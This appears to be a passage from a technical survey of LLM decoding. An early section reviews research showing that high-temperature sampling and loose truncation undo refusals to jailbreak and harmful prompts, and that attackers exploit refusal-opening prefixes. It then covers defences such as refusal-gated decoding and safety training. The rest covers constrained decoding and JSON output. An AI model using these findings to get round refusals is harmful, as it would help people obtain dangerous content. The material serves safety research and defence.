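Sampling has many more chances to change whether a reasoning model refuses, because the model also samples a reasoning trace. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve reasoning models on the 310 requests in StrongReject, which violate usage policies, and 250 prompts from WildJailbreak, which disguise harmful requests. They judged the responses with Llama-Guard, a safety classifier that had matched human labels on 88.2% of a trial set.

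One study sampled five responses to each prompt in smaller subsets of its prompts and reported two main scores. Safe@1 is the average share of safe responses, and Safe@K, with K = 5, is the share of prompts for which all five responses were safe. The study tested decoding settings on two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. Safety fell as the temperature rose, and the 7B model's Safe@K dropped from 30% to less than 20% at a temperature of 1.2.

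Safe@K mostly measures how many prompts a model handles reliably. At the recommended settings (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95), the 7B model had a Safe@1 of 35.3% on StrongReject, and all five of its responses were safe for 15.0% of prompts (Safe@K). If each response had the same independent 35.3% chance of being safe, all five would be safe for only about 0.5% of prompts. The model must therefore have handled some prompts safely nearly every time and failed often on the rest.

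Jiang and colleagues also report that the 14B model in the same family had a Safe@1 score on StrongReject of 42.8% with greedy decoding and 58.0% with sampling. These scores seem to contradict the temperature result, but they are a poor guide to the effect of temperature because the greedy run used all 310 requests and the sampled run used only 60 of them.

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the same settings after giving the 7B and 8B models additional safety training. Their method, PreSafe, trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it starts its reasoning trace. At a temperature of 0.6, PreSafe cut the 7B model's failures to refuse from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongReject and from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak.

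Temperature still had the strongest effect of the three settings. Failures generally rose with temperature, and on WildJailbreak they rose sharply in both models above 0.8. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in this experiment, and its verdicts differed by around 10% from those of the judge in the main tests, so the trend is more reliable than the exact rates.

### Do top-k and top-p matter?

Jiang and colleagues found that top-k and top-p had no significant effect on safety. Chen and colleagues found that failures generally increased as either setting allowed more tokens, though less than they did with temperature, and that safety was visibly worse at extremely high values.

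Differences between the models tested may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues tested models that had become much better at refusing, so there were more refusals that looser sampling could undo.

The two results may also differ because the effect of top-p depends on temperature. In the example with two openings, a temperature of 0.6 raises the refusing token's probability from 0.98 to 0.9985. Any top-p value up to 0.998 then removes the answering token, so changing top-p from 0.8 to 0.95 has no effect. At a temperature of 2, the refusing token's probability is only 0.875, so a top-p of 0.8 still removes the answering token but 0.95 keeps it. Neither group reports testing this explanation.

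Truncation also determines whether high-temperature text is readable. Howard and colleagues found that with the default top-p of 0.9, 70.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses were degenerate at a temperature of 1.5, and 99.97% at 2. The text stayed coherent when they switched to p-less sampling, a truncation rule that adapts to each next-token distribution. A method that makes high temperatures usable for creative writing can therefore also make the model's answer more useful to someone whose request it would otherwise have refused.

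### Refusal-Gated Decoding

Howard and colleagues designed Refusal-Gated Decoding to keep the variety of high-temperature sampling without losing the refusals that a model gives under greedy decoding. It works as follows:

1. The program processes the prompt once and stores the network's intermediate results for reuse.
2. It generates up to three tokens greedily. After each one, it checks whether the text could still be the start of a known refusal. "I" passes, for example, because it could become "I cannot".
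3. If the text fails the check, the program discards the greedy tokens and samples a new response to the prompt at the high temperature.
4. If all three tokens pass, greedy decoding continues. The program returns the greedy response if it still matches a known refusal when it ends or reaches 128 tokens, and otherwise goes back to sampling.

The list of known refusals combines common phrases with 2 to 20 extra openings for each model. The researchers collected the extra openings from each model's own refusals and kept an opening only if at least 98% of the responses that began with it were refusals.

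Discarding the greedy tokens avoids a new mismatch. If the program kept them as a prefix, the sampled response would have to continue an opening that sampling might not have produced. Because the program starts again from the prompt, every prompt that goes to sampling gets the same distribution of responses as it would without the gate.

The researchers tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. They switched off reasoning in the models that offered it. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of greedy refusals on average, and the gate raised this to 98.3%. The table gives the share of greedily refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten responses.

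| Model | Ordinary sampling, temperature 1 | Ordinary sampling, temperature 2 | With the gate, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

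The shares for ordinary sampling are far below the 74% in the two-token example, partly because the risk varies between prompts. If every prompt had the same 6.2% chance of a coherent non-refusal, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests, about 47% of prompts would produce at least one such response in ten tries. The measured share, on nearly the same prompts, was 25.1%.

The gate increased the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3% for prompts that the model did not refuse. Generating a full greedy response first would nearly double the response time. A variant that uses the internal-state classifier to skip the greedy step for clear cases added at most 0.5%, but for six of the seven models this figure excludes the classifier's running time.

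Howard and colleagues also tried separate safety classifiers that sent suspicious prompts to greedy decoding. Two preserved a similar share of refusals. But on JailbreakBench, one of the three prompt sets, they also sent up to 77% of the prompts that the model would have answered to greedy decoding, so those answers lost the variety of high-temperature sampling.

Most of the gate's misses were refusals with unfamiliar openings, such as a remark that the request is illegal. For Qwen2.5-7B, 20.3% of greedy refusals got past the gate at temperature 2. About four fifths of the resulting samples were still refusals, so the overall miss rate was 4.3%.

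When greedy decoding refuses a harmless request, the gate returns that refusal, so the share of harmless requests answered fell by 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points compared with ordinary sampling. The gate adds no protection when greedy decoding would answer a harmful request. The tests stopped every response at 128 tokens, so they provide little evidence about what happens later in a long answer.

### Training refusals to last

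Attackers can exploit the same dependence on a response's opening to get around refusals, which gives developers another reason to address it in training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) criticises the assumption that a well-trained model will always refuse immediately. It cites earlier research that found the first refusing token typically appears within the first 20 tokens of a refusal. If different tokens are sampled there, the model has to refuse from a prefix that its safety training rarely covered.

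Developers can add such prefixes to the training data. Qi and colleagues trained models on responses that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse, according to a summary in *ReviewerToo* (2025), a study of AI-assisted peer review. This teaches the model to recover from a bad opening, whereas the gate is meant to prevent one.

Another approach has the model decide early whether to refuse, but makes that decision depend less on a stock phrase. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write a short assessment and an explicit decision before its response. Training then changes the next-token distribution throughout the assessment, with an effect that peaks near the decision and gradually fades.

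PreSafe acts before the model generates any text. During training, a small classifier uses the model's internal representation of the prompt to predict whether a safer model would refuse. Training uses the classifier's errors to update both the classifier and the model. Developers then remove the classifier, so it adds no computation during generation. The training made some models refuse more harmless requests. On a set of 500 such requests, the 7B model's refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 11.4%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 16.8% to 10.4%.

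## How forbidding tokens changes the odds of whole outputs

A mask rules out particular tokens, so it is more targeted than temperature and truncation, which act on the next-token distribution whatever the text is for. Developers apply masks at every step, a technique called constrained decoding, when an output has to follow strict rules, for example so that another program can read it as JSON (a common data format) or run it as code. A finished output then follows the rules, provided the software that enforces them is correct. But masking changes how probable the valid outputs are relative to each other, and it can turn an output that the model would almost never write into the most common one.

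### Masking and conditioning

In constrained decoding, a program called a checker decides which tokens to allow next. For a simple format, the checker can be a finite automaton, a list of states and the tokens that lead from one state to the next. If the output must be a JSON object containing one integer called x, the first state allows only an opening brace, the next only a quotation mark, and so on. Programming languages need more elaborate checkers that track nested brackets, variable names and types. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists Outlines and XGrammar among the open-source packages for constrained decoding, and OpenAI's API among the commercial services that use it.

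The alternative is rejection sampling, which leaves generation unchanged, checks each finished output and discards the invalid ones. This gives exactly the model's own distribution conditioned on validity, so if one valid output was twice as probable as another before the check, it still is afterwards. However, if valid outputs have a total probability of Z, rejection sampling needs 1/Z attempts on average, or a thousand when one output in a thousand is valid, while masking needs only one.

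### Three random digits

Dang and colleagues show the difference with a model that writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output must contain exactly one 1, which leaves three valid strings.

| String | Unconstrained | Conditioned on validity | Masked at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the first step, both digits can still lead to a valid string, so the mask removes nothing and each has a probability of one half. After a 1, the mask forces the other two digits to be 0, so 100 has a probability of one half. After a 0, the second digit can be either 0 or 1, so 001 and 010 share the remaining half.

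The checker makes no mistakes in this example. The trouble is that a mask records only whether a valid ending exists, and not how probable one is. After a first digit of 0, an unconstrained model would end with a valid string half of the time, but after a 1 it would do so only a quarter of the time. Conditioning takes this into account:

P(v | prefix, valid) ∝ P(v | prefix) × P(valid | prefix, v)

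The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the last factor is the chance that the unconstrained model would finish with a valid output after writing v. For the first digit, the product is 1/2 × 1/2 for 0 and 1/2 × 1/4 for 1, so 0 should be twice as likely as 1. Masking replaces the last factor with 1 whenever it is above zero.

The distortion can grow with the length of the output. Among strings of 20 binary digits with exactly one 1, conditioning gives each string a probability of 5%, but masking still gives the string that starts with 1 a probability of 50%.

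### The general formula

Let P(s) be the unconstrained model's probability for a valid output s, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step on the way to s. Rescaling divides by one of these numbers at every step, so the probability of s under masking is

Q(s) = P(s) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Conditioning divides every output's probability by the same Z, while masking divides it by a product that depends on the path. For 100, the mask removes nothing at the first step and half of the probability at each of the other two, so the product is 1/4 and Q is 1/8 ÷ 1/4 = 1/2. For 001 and 010, the mask removes half only at the last step, so Q is 1/8 ÷ 1/2 = 1/4 for each.

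Masking therefore boosts an output most when it removes the most probability along that output's path. If it removes the same overall share along every path, the outputs' relative odds don't change.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, used earlier to compare next-token distributions, also measures how far Q is from the conditioned distribution over whole outputs. It equals the average of log(Z/(Z₁ × … × Zₙ)) over outputs generated with the mask. With natural logarithms, the divergence in the three-digit example is 0.059. In a more extreme example, devised by Park and colleagues in 2024, the only five-digit strings allowed are 00000 and those that start with 1. The probability of 00000 is 1/17 under conditioning but 1/2 under masking, and the divergence is 0.75.

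### The wrong function name

The same thing happens with real code. Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, asked a code model to complete a line that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The function is called matrix_rank in older versions of PyTorch and linalg.matrix_rank in version 2.0, which the prompt specified.

| Function | Valid in version 2.0 | Unconstrained | Masked |
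|---|---|---|---|
| matrix_rank | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| linalg.matrix_rank | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

Discarding matrix_rank and rescaling the probabilities of the other options would have given the correct function a probability of at least 45%. Token masking instead made matrix_power, which does something different, the most probable choice.

The error starts with the token "matrix", which has a probability of 60.46%. The checker must allow it because valid names such as matrix_power begin that way. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%, but the checker forbids it. That leaves only 0.41% of the probability, so rescaling multiplies the probability of every remaining option by about 244. The model can no longer produce the correct function, because its name starts with different letters.

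To see how often this matters, Li and colleagues collected 419 functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. Version 2 keeps them only under longer names. With greedy decoding and no mask, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B gave the correct version 2 name 7.2% of the time. A mask that allowed only valid names raised this to 18.4%. AdapTrack, a method that can go back and change earlier tokens, reached 54.9% with the same model and the same list of names. So masking helped, but it missed many names that the model had given a good probability. The researchers designed this test to expose the problem, and the gap was smaller on 1,000 real files from GitHub, where accuracy was 21.7% without a mask, 35.6% with one and 49.3% with AdapTrack.

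### Checkers that reject valid programs

A checker is complete if it accepts every valid output and sound if it accepts only valid ones. Checkers for full programming languages are rarely both, because they must check a program before it is finished. For instance, a function call may be valid only because of a definition that comes twenty lines later. If a checker rejects such calls, some valid programs will be missing from the outputs even with perfect conditioning.

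*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type rules. It used an existing checker that enforces syntax and types but does not support calls to functions defined later, imports, user-defined types or type inference. Six models wrote solutions to 159 problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises with automatic tests. Each model had ten attempts per problem, each limited to 1,000 tokens and 300 seconds. The results below are for a temperature of 0.1.

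| Model | Passed tests, no mask | Passed tests, masked | Compiled, no mask | Compiled, masked | Hit a limit, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 6.0% |
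| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 4.4% |

For every model, masking lowered the share of programs that passed the tests. The same happened at higher temperatures and on a second set of 390 problems, where Biagiola and colleagues tested the weakest and strongest models. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of the 24 comparisons. For four of the six models, masking also lowered the share of programs that compiled, although the checker is meant to prevent compilation errors. Without a mask, almost no programs were left incomplete by reaching the token or time limit.

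Time limits explain only part of the loss. Qwen2.5 32B lost ten percentage points on HumanEval, but only 3.5% of its masked programs hit a time limit. Some of the others failed because the checker crashed. Masked programs that compiled were also slightly less likely to pass the tests, at about 80% compared with 84% without a mask.

One HumanEval problem shows how a program can compile and still be wrong. The task is to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without a mask, Gemma 2 2B wrote a loop that called isPalindrome and defined that function below the loop, which TypeScript allows. With the mask, the checker blocked the call because the function did not exist yet. The model had already written "is", so it completed the name as isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then defined a helper function, isN, and never used it. As with "matrix_",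 a harmless-looking fragment had left the model with only bad options.

Such conflicts are common. Of 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without a mask and that compiled, the checker rejected 982, or 23%.

Biagiola and colleagues also compared the average loss per token of masked and unmasked programs. Loss is higher for text that the model considers less likely. At a temperature of 0.1, masked programs had a significantly higher loss on 22.5% of tasks and a significantly lower loss on 1.8%. But on tasks that Gemma 2 2B solved both with and without the mask, the losses were nearly identical. This fits the idea that masking does damage where the checker blocks the model's usual solution and has little effect elsewhere.

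### Forbidding a single space

The TypeScript test cannot separate the effect of an incomplete checker from the distortion that any mask causes. Biagiola and colleagues therefore used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which they could write a complete grammar. They then removed features from the grammar one at a time. Every TOML file has an equivalent without these features. Three models each made ten attempts at 100 tasks, and the table gives the share of outputs that exactly matched the reference file.

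| Rule enforced by the mask | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Full TOML grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted keys | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

With the full grammar, masking clearly helped the smallest model, which otherwise made many syntax errors, but made no difference to the largest. So stepwise masking can be well worth using when the checker is complete and the model often breaks the rules.

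Forbidding the space in "name = 1" cut the largest model's score by 97%. This was the smallest change to the grammar, but it did the most damage, probably because the model gives that space a very high probability every time it finishes a name. Forbidding comments has little effect if the model rarely writes them. The damage depends on how much probability the mask removes, not on how important the forbidden feature looks to a programmer.

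The 97% figure warrants some caution because the largest model hit the 60-second limit in 86.5% of attempts under this rule, and the token limit in only 10.6%. Faster software might have let some of the timed-out attempts finish.

### Loops and endless whitespace

Masking keeps a valid ending possible but does not guarantee that the model will reach one. Dang and colleagues describe a model that keeps opening new braces in a JSON object. Every brace is allowed, since enough closing braces could follow, but the output is invalid if it reaches the length limit before they do. When they tested masking on JSON function calls with a limit of 128 tokens, about 5% of outputs did not match the required format.

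A model can get stuck even more easily on whitespace, because JSON allows any number of spaces and line breaks between its elements. Suppose a model is about to open with a friendly sentence and gives ordinary words a probability of 0.98, a line break 0.0199 and an opening brace 0.0001. After the mask removes the words, the line break has a probability of 0.995 and the brace 0.005. If these odds stayed the same, the model would write 199 line breaks on average before the brace, and greedy decoding would never produce the brace. The odds may well get worse, since language models tend to keep repeating a token once they have started to repeat it.

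A mask that enforces a format can't always allow the end-of-text token, which would be the simplest fix for endless text, because stopping before the last brace would break the format. A developer can instead forbid long runs of whitespace in the grammar, but the TOML results suggest that rules about spacing can also cause harm.

Loops also occur with complete checkers. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, built one for a restricted version of the Lua programming language and used it to generate new abilities for video game characters. They proved that any finished script would run in the game without errors, but could not prove that the model would finish a script. In 80 runs with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, the method failed only when the output passed 1,500 tokens, typically because the model repeated itself indefinitely. They explain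 that a model can get the rules slightly wrong and then get stuck.

In the TypeScript tests, blocking isPalindrome also sometimes led to a loop. When greedy decoding causes loops in GPT-2, the model gives the looping tokens very high probabilities. The masked programs that hit a limit, however, were extremely improbable under their model's own distribution, probably because the mask keeps removing the tokens that would lead out of the loop.

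### Repairing the odds during generation

For code, rejection sampling often takes little extra compute. Between 92% and 98% of the unmasked HumanEval programs in the table compiled, so rejecting finished programs that fail in the real compiler would require few extra attempts on average. The real compiler also accepts calls to functions defined later. On a difficult problem, however, repeated attempts may all fail in the same way.

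Masking ignores the chance that a prefix will end validly, and when valid outputs are rare, the program has to estimate that chance. Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates it from earlier samples for the same prompt. Li and colleagues write that the method, called ASAp, first assumes that any prefix it has not explored will end validly, then lowers the estimate each time the checker forbids a token.

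Suppose the first sample in the three-digit example is 100. The checker forbade half of the probability after "1" and half again after "10", so the estimated chance of a valid ending after "1" falls to 1/4, which is correct. The estimate for "0" is still 1, so the next sample starts with 0 with probability 0.8, which is too high. Once later samples have covered both branches after "0", its estimate falls to 1/2 and the odds of starting with 0 rather than 1 become two to one, which is correct.

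ASAp needs many samples. Its first output for a prompt comes from ordinary masking, so a user who needs only one output gains nothing. ASAp also did not do well when Li and colleagues, who developed the competing method AdapTrack, tested it with Mistral-7B, drawing 2,000 samples per problem in most of the tests. The KL divergence averaged 11.46 for ordinary masking, 11.90 for ASAp and 9.97 for AdapTrack. All the values for a problem include the same unknown constant, so only the differences are meaningful. ASAp clearly beat masking only on the five-digit example.

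AdapTrack uses the same kind of estimate but applies it to the output in progress. After the checker forbids "rank", the corrected probability of starting with "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise deletes it and chooses a different token. It makes a similar decision for each earlier token whose odds have changed. Li and colleagues prove that this gives the right relative odds among the outputs that AdapTrack explored. This guarantee is weaker than matching the conditioned distribution over all outputs.

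AdapTrack needed about 20% more runs of the network than masking when the old TensorFlow names were valid, and about 60% more when they were not. Going back at most eight tokens gave nearly all of the benefit. But these completions were only a few tokens long, and the increase could be different for a whole program. A chat service that displays text as the model writes it would also have to delete words it had already shown.

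Backtracking cannot fully make up for an incomplete checker. On the TypeScript version of the second problem set, StarCoder2 7B's greedy solutions passed the tests 56.7% of the time without a mask, 52.1% with a mask and 54.4% with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the checker.

Dang and colleagues instead look ahead. The simpler of their two methods works backwards through the automaton to find which states can still reach a valid ending within the length limit, and forbids any token that leads elsewhere. This rules out the endless braces, and every function call in their tests satisfied the format. Generation took 1.10 times as long as with no constraint, compared with 1.08 times for an ordinary mask.

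Their second method also estimates how probable a valid ending is. It trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, on two million samples from the language model. With this simpler model, unlike with the language model, the program can calculate the chance of a valid ending exactly, and it uses the result to adjust the next-token distribution. Because the simpler model is an approximation, the program generates several texts in parallel, regularly dropping those that are overrepresented relative to the target distribution and copying those that are underrepresented. The output of this technique, called sequential Monte Carlo, approaches the conditioned distribution as the number of parallel texts grows.

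On 500 tasks that required an SQL query, Llama 3.1 8B wrote one that returned the right result 59.8% of the time with an ordinary mask and a single text. With eight parallel texts, the mask reached 67.2% and the second method 69.1%, so most of the improvement came from running texts in parallel. With a single text, the second method scored only 56.2%, worse than the mask. It also made generation 3.1 to 10.2 times slower, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. Both methods require a finite automaton, which limits them to rules simpler than the type system of a full programming language.

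### Training with the mask

Developers can also change the model to fit the checker. Biagiola and colleagues trained two models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for any program that the TypeScript checker accepted, whether or not it solved the problem, and 0 otherwise. For Qwen2.5 32B, the share of programs generated with the mask that passed the HumanEval tests rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% that the retrained model scored without a mask. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap between masked and unmasked scores almost closed, but only because the unmasked score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The training problems came from the same sets as the test problems, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

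In *Language Models Need Some Space*, Cesario (2026) suggests reducing the number of ways to write the same program, either by preprocessing the training data or by changing the programming language or the network. For example, if every training file used the same spacing, a checker that required that spacing would rarely have to interfere.

Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, includes the mask in the training loss. Suppose the vocabulary is x, y and z, the next token in the training text is x, and the checker allows only x and y. If the model gives x, y and z probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the ordinary loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20. Constraint-aware training first removes z and rescales, so x has a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Moving probability from z equally to x and y would lower the ordinary loss but leave the new one unchanged. The model therefore doesn't have to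 learn to avoid z, since the mask will remove it during decoding.

This eliminates the mismatch because training fits the same distribution that masked generation uses. If the three valid digit strings were equally common in the training data, a model that fitted the data perfectly would give a first digit of 1 a probability of 1/3, and masking would produce each string a third of the time. However, the target is the distribution of the training text, not the conditioned distribution of an existing model.

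Kim expected models trained with the mask to need less capacity and tested this on an artificial language with 61 variable names, of which 12 were usable at any point. In theory, the network's last layer before the output needs a width of at least 11 when trained with the mask and 24 when trained without it. At a width of 11, training with the mask came within 0.0004 of the lowest possible loss. Training without it was still 0.05 above the lowest possible loss at a width of 64. The networks were small, and Kim reports no tests on real programs.

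The method also assumes that the checker accepts all of the training text. The TypeScript checker would reject every call to a function defined later, so developers would first have to rewrite or discard programs that contain such calls. The checker also has to run whenever the model generates text, because training does nothing to keep forbidden tokens improbable. Without the mask, the model could choose them most of the time.

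## Whether forcing JSON makes models reason worse

Developers often use constrained decoding to produce JSON. A JSON object consists of named fields between braces. The response to a school mathematics problem might have the working in a field named "reasoning" and the number 460 in a field named "answer". A schema lists the fields that an object must have and what each may contain. For example, it might require "answer" to be an integer. To enforce the schema, software converts it into a checker and masks every token that would violate the schema.

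Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether forcing JSON output makes models reason worse. A developer who switches from free text to enforced JSON usually changes four things at once: the wording of the prompt, the format of the model's working, the order of the working and the answer, and the token mask. The early experiments also changed all four together, so any of them could have caused the measured losses.

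### The reported losses

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used three reasoning tasks. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. In Last Letter, the model must join the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "NRDN". In Shuffled Objects, it must work out who holds what after a series of swaps.

Tam and colleagues compared free text with two ways of getting JSON. The first described the schema in the prompt without masking any tokens. The second used JSON mode, a setting in commercial services and some open software that should ensure valid JSON. They assumed that JSON mode works by masking.

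| Model and task | Free text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |

Field order explains the near-zero scores on Last Letter, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In JSON mode, all its responses put the answer field before the reasoning field. Because a model writes from left to right, it had to give its four-letter answer before writing any reasoning. A schema that puts the reasoning first would prevent this, and a mask would then enforce that order.

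Invalid JSON explains another large drop in accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on GSM8K in free text but 23.4% when instructed to answer in JSON, and a parser could not read 60% of its JSON responses. When Tam and colleagues asked for JSON without specifying a schema, it scored 87.0%.

Neither explanation accounts for the result of Llama 3 8B on Last Letter, where instructing the model to answer in JSON lowered its score by 42 percentage points. Only 0.15% of those responses were unreadable and no mask was used, so the drop must come from the prompt or from writing the reasoning as JSON.

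JSON sometimes improved accuracy. On DDXPlus, where a model picks a diagnosis from 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in free text, 60.3% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers led to fewer mistakes in choosing one.

With OpenAI's newer schema enforcement, GPT-4o-mini scored lower than in free text on GSM8K (91.7% vs. 94.6%) but higher on Last Letter (86.1% vs. 83.1%). Both gaps are smaller than the variation between wordings of the free-text prompt.

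### Unmatched prompts

Later that year, Kurt (2024) replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of dottxt, which makes constrained-decoding software and so had a commercial interest in the answer. His main objection was that the prompts differed. The free-text prompt for Last Letter specified the response format. The JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B included an instruction to "use the tool" but did not mention JSON, the field names or what the tool was.

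The grading also favoured free text. Tam and colleagues used a second language model to find the final answer in each response, and it accepted variants such as "e-S-S-E" for ESSE. On one set of recorded free-text responses, this method gave an accuracy of 57%. A strict search for the wording requested in the prompt gave 35%, which is closer to what a program would get if it needed the answer in a fixed place.

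Kurt rewrote the prompts and ran Llama 3 8B with and without enforced structure. Enforcement raised its score from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects. These gains are small. Last Letter has 150 questions, so four points is six questions. His schema allowed only answers of four capital letters, so enforcement also gave the model information about the correct length.

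Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated the test with slightly improved prompts. He confirmed that enforced JSON was about as good as free text or better for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o-mini also did about equally well either way on GSM8K and Last Letter, but not on Shuffled Objects:

| Prompt for Shuffled Objects | Free text | Function calling | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
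|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 95.1% | 79.7% | 81.7% | 89.8% |
| Three worked examples | 92.7% | 69.5% | 62.6% | 65.9% |

In Castillo's tests, OpenAI's function-calling interface often returned invalid JSON when given no worked examples, so he allowed up to three retries. With three examples, it did about as badly as the enforced schema, and with none it did worse. The mask is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the loss on this task.

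### JSONSchemaBench and the blocked comma

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compares constrained-decoding packages on speed and on how many of about 10,000 real schemas they support. It also tests Llama 3.1 8B on the three disputed tasks with prompts based on Kurt's, giving the model the same JSON instructions with and without a mask.

| Task | No mask | Outlines | Llamacpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
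|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 81.6% | 82.4% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| Last Letter | 50.7% | 53.3% | 52.0% | 51.2% | 54.0% |
| Shuffled Objects | 52.6% | 53.0% | 52.6% | 52.7% | 55.9% |

No package lowered the score on any task. Geng and colleagues suggest that Guidance did best because it uses token healing, which repairs awkward token boundaries. They published the benchmark in the Guidance project's own repository, so an independent repetition would be useful. The comparison did not test whether free text would have been better than JSON, because every prompt included JSON instructions.

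Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a mask could still cause a wrong answer. The correct answer is 89000, which the model would normally write as "89,000", but the schema requires an integer, and JSON integers cannot contain commas.

Suppose that after "89" the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the comma, 0.06 to the token "0" and 0.04 to the token "000". The mask removes the comma, and rescaling raises the other two probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40. Greedy decoding picks "0", so the prefix becomes "890". If the model then writes the three zeros it would have written after the comma, the answer is 890000, which is a valid integer but ten times too large.

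A developer could avoid the problem by accepting a string in the answer field and removing commas afterwards. GSM8K scores were higher with masking, which suggests that such errors were rare or that other corrections outweighed them.

### Drafting first, then formatting

If models reason worse when they write their working as JSON, they can write it in free text and then convert the result to JSON. Tam and colleagues tried this and got nearly the same scores as with free text for most models. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, developed the idea into a method called Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding. The model first answers the question without a mask. The program then adds this draft to the prompt, and the same model or a smaller one writes the final JSON with a mask.

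Their explanation starts from the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens at each step. A model that is about to write "The answer is" gives an opening brace very little probability, so the mask changes the distribution drastically. The model is much more likely to write the brace without the mask if the prompt contains a finished answer, so the mask then changes the distribution less.

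In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, and the schema had a single field for the answer. With the mask alone, the model wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. With a draft, it wrote 14, the correct answer. But the schema left no room for working, so the draft may have helped just by letting the model solve the equation first.

The main tests are better evidence, because the JSON schemas for the mathematics tasks included a list of steps. Across four datasets and six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, drafting raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%, compared with using a mask alone. On GSM8K, the gain was 24.6 percentage points for a 1.5B model and 8.7 for a 14B model.

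Reddy and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the mask, using 500 problems from MATH, a harder mathematics dataset. The table combines that test with their main results. The column "JSON prompt, valid JSON only" comes from the main results and counts a response as correct only if it also follows the schema.

| Model size | Ordinary prompt | JSON prompt, any format | JSON prompt, valid JSON only | JSON prompt and mask | Draft, then mask |
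|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
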